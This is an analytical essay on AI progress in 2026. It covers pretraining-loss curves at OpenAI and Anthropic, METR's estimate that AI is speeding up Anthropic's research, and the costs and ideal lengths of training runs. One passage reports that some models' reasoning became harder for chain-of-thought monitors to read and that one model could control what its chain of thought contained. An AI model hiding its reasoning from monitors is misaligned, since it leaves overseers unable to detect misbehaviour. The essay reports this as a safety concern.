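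Two years of stored progress would be roughly enough to explain the whole fall. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute rises about 180-fold in two years. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, every tenfold increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss, so a 180-fold increase removes about 60%. With the invented floor of 0.6, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.72, slightly below that of its best model in November. A different floor would change this figure considerably, but a backlog of that size is clearly large enough to matter.

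The account explains Spud's own loss less well. GPT-5.5 only matched the loss of GPT-4.5, a model more than a year older, and most of the fall came after GPT-5.5. Spud's first release wasn't unusually strong as a finished model either. Epoch AI's index scores GPT-5.5 at 158.6 and GPT-5.4 at 156.2, a gain of 2.4 points. That is about what the trend predicted, since the frontier normally rises by 1.9 points in the seven weeks between them. If OpenAI did release a backlog, it seems to have spread it over several base models, with Spud as an early and fairly modest part.

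If the backlog account is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out, whereas under the AI-assistance account, help from AI should grow as the models improve. The first few base models of 2027 will help distinguish the two, although a developer that keeps adding chips could delay the slowdown.

Under the backlog account, much of the 2026 fall was also a return to trend. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra falls by about 0.04 a year and passes through 0.80 in December 2025, when OpenAI's newest model was near 0.90. By that standard, OpenAI fell behind from 2023 to 2025 and caught up in 2026. However, the line was drawn to end at GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model would be on trend whatever its value.

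### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured loss, which would undermine both accounts, since they assume that the bend is real. The best-defined problem is a change of tokenizer. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k and that OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code (another invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to 0.859 on the old tokenizer's scale. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by 0.05 instead of 0.006.

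Failing to correct for the tokenizer switch would therefore make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It wouldn't produce the 2026 fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The small amount of held-out text is another weakness. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all the scores together and has little effect on the comparison. The remaining random noise would scatter the points up and down, and would be unlikely to lower the loss further with each new base model. The more serious danger is that a small sample of one company's code may represent general text poorly.

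Testing on recent code could also favour recent models, which have seen newer programming libraries and more code written by AI. This effect seems to have been weak until the end of 2025, since GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4 on the same text despite its much newer training data. On balance the fall looks real, but the exact ratio between the two slopes is unreliable.

### Anthropic's curve

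Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December in response to Pachocki. Anthropic uses different text, on which losses are much lower, so only the shapes are comparable. These are the values that 机器之心 gives:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
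| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Mythos Preview was the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. Fable 5 has exactly the same loss, which suggests that the two share a base model or use very similar ones. Loss fell by 0.029 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, almost as much as it fell from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However striking the model seemed, this drop did not put it ahead of the earlier trend. Between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 a year. At that rate, it would have reached 0.231 by April 2026, but Mythos Preview reached only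 0.250. A straight line is a demanding standard, though, because losses should flatten as they near their floor.

Anthropic's released models show at most a modest acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and at about the same rate from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5. Across the unreleased models, it fell by 0.013 in the three months from August to November, or about 0.05 a year. That is two and a half times the earlier rate, but this estimate is based on three models. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

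This comparison supports the backlog explanation for much of OpenAI's fall. Both companies used AI systems in their research, but only OpenAI, whose pre-training had stalled, shows a sharp bend. The recent unreleased Claude models don't rule out a smaller acceleration shared by both companies.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about half the estimate for GPT-4.5, so the phrase "larger base models" may not describe them well. Better algorithms and data must explain much of their lower losses.

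Staff at both companies see improvements sooner than customers do. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model at 0.238, almost level with Fable 5.2, which it released later. By November, its best internal model was at 0.225, or 0.012 below Fable 5.2.

### What the new models could do

The contrast with earlier models is clearest in mathematics. In December 2024, the best models were approaching full marks on AIME, a contest for school students. OpenAI then spent more than a year giving its models open research problems. According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki said that once the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat.

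OpenAI published 372 of these results on a single day in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as most important in mathematics, and at least three are at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. A computer-checked proof accompanies 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs in the first days and repaired 14, which is normal for research mathematics.

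Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000, so heavy spending on each problem doesn't explain the results. Lucky counterexamples make up only 21% of them.

It is harder to tell how sudden the improvement was. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of 9%. If an earlier model had managed 0.5%, it would have produced 20 results, and the next model's 372 would look like a sudden jump. On a test with 20 questions, the same improvement would raise the score from about zero to two. Mathematics had so many unsolved problems that the first model able to solve even a modest share of them produced more results at once than any department could. The ability may have crossed a threshold at a loss of 0.76, but the number of papers isn't good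 evidence for how sharp the threshold was. Post-training also changed between models, so the loss alone doesn't explain the results.

Claude reached a comparable level at about the same time. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's base models had improved much more smoothly than OpenAI's, so a sharp bend in the loss doesn't seem necessary for a dramatic new ability.

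On broader measures, Anthropic's first models of this generation were a moderate step. Epoch AI scores Fable 5, released in June, at 161.0, compared with 158.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, and 156.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Comparing only Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 gives a gain of 4.7 points in eight weeks, more than twice what the trend would predict. But the confidence intervals are about 10 points wide, and Mythos Preview, which has the same loss as Fable 5, had existed since April.

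Other changes matter more directly for safety. According to Pachocki's figures, OpenAI's models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity as well as mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8. The agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, the period from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down is also harder to supervise, because monitoring systems often read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that some of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. 机器之心 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, when told to control what its chain of thought contains, did so better than earlier Claude models.

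Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Nobody knows what they will be, and existing tests may not cover them. He also thinks an avalanche like the one in mathematics could happen in pre-training research itself as soon as 2027. That seems less certain, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while an idea about pre-training often needs an expensive experiment to show whether it works at scale.

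If progress continues at METR's later rate, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after the unreleased model's 0.732 in November. At the rate that held from 2022 to early 2026, it would take about a year and a half to two and a half years.

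## One jump or a faster trend: reading the 2026 capability data

Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the bend that Cotra and Denain date to February 2026 is weak evidence about finished models. Finished models clearly improved a great deal in 2026. The dispute is over whether they made one jump and then returned to their earlier rate of improvement, or began to improve faster.

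### Why a few releases can't settle it

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. A new model might then arrive 8 points above the trend, with progress continuing at 15 points a year, or the rate might rise to 29 points a year. The table shows the points gained since the change in each case.

| Months since the change | Old trend | Jump of 8, then 15 a year | New rate of 29 a year |
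|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 43.5 |

The values in the last two columns cross after about seven months, so they are nearly the same for much of the first year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for the newest models are about 10 points wide, so the typical error is about 3 points. To detect the one-point gap at six months, an analyst would need to average about 36 models released at the same moment, assuming their errors are independent. At 12 months the gap is 6 points, twice the typical error of a single score. At 18 months it is 13 points, which is easy to detect.

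The columns also differ widely in the first month, but this helps only if the analyst knows when the change began. Long gaps between releases can make a faster trend look like a jump. Suppose the rate rose to 29 points a year seven months before a release, and the company released nothing in between. The new model would then be about 8 points above the old trend, just as it would be after a jump.

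### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to answer this question for one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, and their combined work equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free tokens.

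METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range matters more than the confidence interval because its low end would mean almost no acceleration.

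When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its rate of progress.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's notes on its method, lists several weaknesses in the index. Most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and few models have both the internal and public results needed to link the two sets. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that model, adds that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. The two indexes give different rates of progress. On Epoch AI's index, Claude gained 19 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet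 in February 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 a year. On the AECI, it gained 34 points from the same starting point to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, or about 21 a year. The later end date may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also had limited access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

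### The case against a single jump

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the obvious candidate for a jump. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) lists AECI scores from METR's appendix: 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 178.6 for Model 4, an internal model that Anthropic trained in September and October.

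A rough calculation shows how much depends on Model 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, so at 15 points a year the old trend reaches about 165 in October 2026. If Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points had been the only change, Anthropic's best model that month would have scored about 171. Model 4 beat that by 7 points, more than twice the typical error. For Opus 5.5, released in September, the same calculation gives 170, and it did better by only 4 or 5 points, which could be partly noise. (The calculation starts from one model's score, so an error in that score would shift both results.)

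The estimated acceleration also rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added the newest internal models, Mowshowitz reports. After a single jump, it should have shrunk as later models returned to the old rate. METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result, since one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. 机器之心 reports that an even newer internal model, from November, scores well above Fable 5.2, which again suggests that progress hasn't gone back to its old pace.

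### A jump and a faster trend together

The LessWrong commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and thinks Anthropic had both a jump and a moderate change of slope. The main reason is that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. If better algorithms alone had made Mythos Preview so strong, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic gave it much less compute.

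Model size is one possible explanation for the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, part of the jump came from spending more on one model, and progress might slow again as compute returns to its trend.

Allowing for a jump at Mythos, dprkay finds that the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier slope. Adding a ten-week delay before the slope changes raises the ratio to 1.69. A delay is plausible because researchers need time to learn how to use a better model, and the models they build with its help take months to train. On this reading, Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

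Without the Mythos models, the trend is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. That pace can't last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have been training Opus on Mythos's output, a form of distillation that would let Opus catch up quickly and then slow down.

A jump combined with a change of slope fits both Opus 4.7 and Model 4, and neither change alone does. But the combined account has more parameters, and Anthropic has released too few leading models to test them all. Some of the data points also aren't independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one base model, only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. The whole pattern could also be noise, as dprkay concedes.

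### One acceleration per company

The capability indexes had already changed slope once before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a good method for telling a jump from a change of slope. For each of four capability measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to early models only, forecast the scores of later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It preferred the curves with the smallest forecast errors over the following six months. In some versions of the test, it filled in daily scores between releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

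On three of the measures, including its own index and METR's time horizons, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so their arrival in 2024 brought both a jump and a faster trend. Several other curves fit almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Developers have not used much reinforcement learning on tasks like this, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on abilities that are harder to grade may not have sped up at all.

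*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a note posted after METR's report, looks at each company separately. It attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, which pulled ahead and was the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and the change is visible in public scores as well as in the AECI. By this analysis, each company doubled its pace once, and the frontier didn't double its pace twice, although the two reports give that impression when read one after the other.

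A similar effect appears in AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

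nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. This is plausible, but Anthropic sold its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the break that METR found. The explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have started small and increased this kind of training sharply later in 2025. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the initial acceleration. It quotes an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, but the published text identifies it only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

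If Anthropic is now ahead and improving faster, the industry's frontier should soon rise faster too. Epoch AI's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024. A clear upward bend in 2027 would support METR's estimate, while no bend would suggest that the AECI exaggerates Anthropic's progress.

### Time horizons and Google's index

METR's time horizons also suggest that progress accelerated before 2026. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update in early 2026 raised this to roughly tenfold a year, a doubling every three and a half months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's measured pace therefore hardly changed during a year in which Anthropic's internal index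 suggests that the pace doubled. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because METR's trend covers every company and a line fitted to several years of data responds slowly to a recent change.

The steady rate also counts against predictions of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but there was no sign of this by November 2026.

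Long time horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to METR's statistical method that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. At the current pace, a 20% difference is only about five weeks of progress. Converting index scores into hours is less reliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 and calculated 87 hours for Mythos Preview from its index score. Seven months later, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached at most 27 hours, although on a new and harder set of tasks.

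Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with records of real work. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its agents' own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Some of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could have completed, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of the others. Still, these comparisons are a good reason to doubt that when the slope of a benchmark index doubles, useful work also improves twice as fast.

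Google DeepMind's account contrasts with Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more compute and investment in its organisation. It saw no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

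By the company's account, Argon was therefore an above-trend jump. One model isn't enough to confirm this, for the same reason that Mythos Preview alone wasn't enough to answer the question for Anthropic. The company's position is also less clear than it was in October. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

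### Why the cause matters

Suppose a dangerous ability requires 45 more points on the index. At 15 points a year, it is three years away. A single jump of 8 points shortens that to about two and a half years, while a rate of 29 points a year shortens it to about 19 months. The further away the ability is, the more the two forecasts differ.

A faster trend can also end, depending on what caused it. A trend caused by a rapid increase in reinforcement learning should fade if dprkay is right that this training already takes such a large share of compute that Anthropic may be unable to double it again. If AI systems that speed up research are the cause, the trend could last longer, because each improvement helps produce the next.

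According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic believed in April that human research had caused the upward bend. By November, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica notes that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. The 80% estimate is much less certain, and the evidence for it is largely secret. METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, two of whom named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

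If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the calculation without having seen the unredacted report. If half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model with equal weights,

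research output = √(labour × compute)

Tripling the output without extra compute therefore requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, because algorithms may contribute more than half of normal progress and the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The required multiple must also rise over time, since researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra guesses it is now about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

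AI's contribution would then have to keep growing just to hold the rate at 29 points a year. If it grows faster than that, the trend steepens further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

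Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of post-training gains, is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the added labour produces more research despite limited compute, and the added research produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first stage is now strong, but the second is more doubtful. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest bottlenecks, but progress could still slow later if compute for experiments runs short or if progress depends on algorithms that work only in larger training runs. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

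Anthropic's safety policy also depends on this distinction. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. One large jump would not meet the first condition. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

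## Whether training runs will become rarer and larger

If developers trained new base models less often, each would be a bigger step even if the trend stayed the same. At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute rises 54-fold in 18.4 months but about 2,500-fold in three years. There are good reasons to expect longer gaps. The biggest runs will soon cost billions of dollars and require enormous sites, and they can fail. In 2026, however, the leading companies released models every few months, and Anthropic trained most of its models with surprisingly little compute.

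### What a training run costs

The price of a run depends mainly on how much useful arithmetic each chip does and what an hour of its time costs. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it trains with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer gets 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, and pays $2 an hour for each chip:

cost = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

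A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP costs about $14 billion.

These assumptions are now rather old. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed, and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, though they cost more to rent. The table assumes $4 an hour for a Blackwell chip and the same 40% efficiency.

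| Chip and number format | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $140 million | $1.4 billion | $14 billion |
| H100, 8-bit | $70 million | $700 million | $7 billion |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | $110 million | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | $56 million | $560 million | $5.6 billion |

These prices cover only the final run, without experiments, failed attempts or salaries.

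Useful models can cost far less to train. *MAI-1* (Lockwood) describes MAI-Base-1, a Microsoft model with 35 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token). Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 Blackwell chips. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7 million and take nine days on those chips in 16-bit arithmetic.

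Whether the price of a training run is a barrier depends on the developer's budget. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $140 million run would have taken about a third of the 2023 budget, but equals about 31 hours of spending at the 2026 rate. A $14 billion run would still take more than a third of a year's spending at that rate, and much of that money has to go to serving customers.

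Cost could therefore make the largest runs rare. In its June 2026 keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026*, Microsoft AI predicted that compute for frontier models would grow another thousandfold in the next few years. At the historical growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take 4.6 years. If all that growth went into one run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's, the run would cost about $175 billion, even if chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 35% a year. No company could afford several such runs a year. But the predicted compute may include experiments and reinforcement learning spread over many models.

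An older forecast implies slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* predicted that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million (90% confidence interval: $55 million to $1.5 billion) and assumed that the cost would then rise only about 1.6-fold a year. With the same improvement in chips, runs would grow 2.1-fold a year and take three years to grow tenfold.

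### Power, chips and failed runs

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and one of 10²⁸ needs 3.2 million. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that 200,000 H100s need 300 megawatts, so the larger run would need 4.8 gigawatts. The same comment puts each leading company's total supply in late 2025 at 1 to 2 gigawatts. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov considers it plausible that OpenAI will have more than 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and discusses 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. On these figures, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take nearly all the power a leading company might have at the end of 2026, or about half of what it might have a year later.

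A gigawatt site usually takes one to several years to build and connect to power, so a company has to choose the rough size of its biggest runs long in advance. But a run doesn't have to fit into one site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

Chip supply is harder to get around. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. You finds that spending on compute has grown faster than this at both OpenAI (threefold a year) and Anthropic (fourfold), so the two companies have probably been buying a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. If the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year and chip supply grew only 2.5-fold, their share of new chips would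 rise tenfold in about four years. If runs could grow only as fast as supply, a tenfold increase in their size would take 30 months instead of 18.

The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may soon face such a limit. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, also relays a report that K4 will be significantly larger than K3.

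A chip shortage would make Moonshot's releases rarer but would not necessarily make the steps in compute larger. If the company had half as many chips and trained for twice as long, each run would use the same compute as before. Moonshot would also have twice as long to find better algorithms or learn them from rivals. If algorithms improve threefold a year, going from a release every six months to one a year would raise the algorithmic gain per release from 1.7-fold to threefold. Customers would see a somewhat bigger improvement with each release, although Moonshot would still be falling behind its rivals.

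Large runs also break down more often. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 loses one every 26 minutes. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites a log that Meta's engineers kept while training the OPT model as showing that Meta couldn't train continuously for more than a day or two on 128 servers. Checkpoints limit the lost work to whatever was done since the last save.

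A mistake in the design or the data is more serious, because it can waste the whole run. Suppose a run costs 100 units and has a one-in-five chance of a fatal flaw that the developer discovers only at the end. If the developer repeats failed runs until one works, a successful model costs 125 units on average. If the developer first does a 10-unit pilot run that reveals three-quarters of such flaws, the average cost falls to about 119, and the developer also gets a smaller model to sell. The risk of failure is therefore a reason to build up to a very large run in stages, although a developer that skips the stages and fails may leave a long gap between models. OpenAI's Spud, which may have released two years of stored progress, came after such a period of trouble.

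### Anthropic's runs in 2026

On 4 December, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier, and some took much less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning. At the prices above, most Claude models of 2026 therefore cost less than $140 million each to train.

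Run sizes at Anthropic seem to have grown more slowly than its budget. In a 2025 note that Willison reproduces, the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that future models would be much bigger. Thirty million dollars buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. If runs had grown 4.5-fold a year from there, they would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP early in 2026 and more than twice that by the autumn. Both the starting figure and the comparison between different kinds of Claude model are rough, but the company clearly used most of its extra compute for things other than the final runs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan explaining that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic also has many more customers to serve.

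The word "most" leaves room for larger runs at the top of the range. Nesov, replying to backslashN, argues that the Mythos and Fable models could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and suggests 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. The comment on *My picture of the present in AI* had put Mythos and Spud at about 10²⁷. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next and bigger model, whose pre-training the company has postponed to January 2027. That is five times his figure for Fable 5, an increase that takes about 13 months on the historical trend. If these guesses are right, Anthropic begins a new largest model roughly once a year and releases smaller or further-trained models in between.

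Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on its research. This would remove much of the pressure to make runs rarer, but companies might still keep making them larger, because a developer with excellent algorithms can get a better model by applying them to ten times the compute. Anthropic also believes its training is more efficient than its rivals', so other companies may need bigger runs to keep up.

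### How long a run should last

A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. If it starts early, the run can last longer. If it waits, it can use better chips, a bigger budget and better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the best compromise. Suppose that a run started at time S does useful work at a rate of H₀e^(gS) and keeps that rate until the deadline T. Here g is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of everything the developer fixes at the start. The total work done is

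F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

and a small delay changes it at the rate

dF/dS = H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. If a run is longer than that, starting it a day later would raise the rate of work by more than enough to make up for the lost day.

If conditions improve threefold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and the best run lasts 0.91 years, about 11 months. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, g is 2.60 and the best run lasts 4.6 months. Faster progress therefore favours shorter runs. (The 13.5 is slightly too high for this purpose, because it includes growth that came from making runs longer. Without that part, the answer is about 5.3 months.)

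The formula also shows how little a developer loses by missing the best length:

| Length of run | Share of the best possible result, threefold growth | Share of the best possible result, 13.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 41% | 76% |
| 3 months | 57% | 92% |
| 6 months | 86% | 96% |
| 9 months | 98% | 75% |
| 12 months | nearly 100% | 52% |

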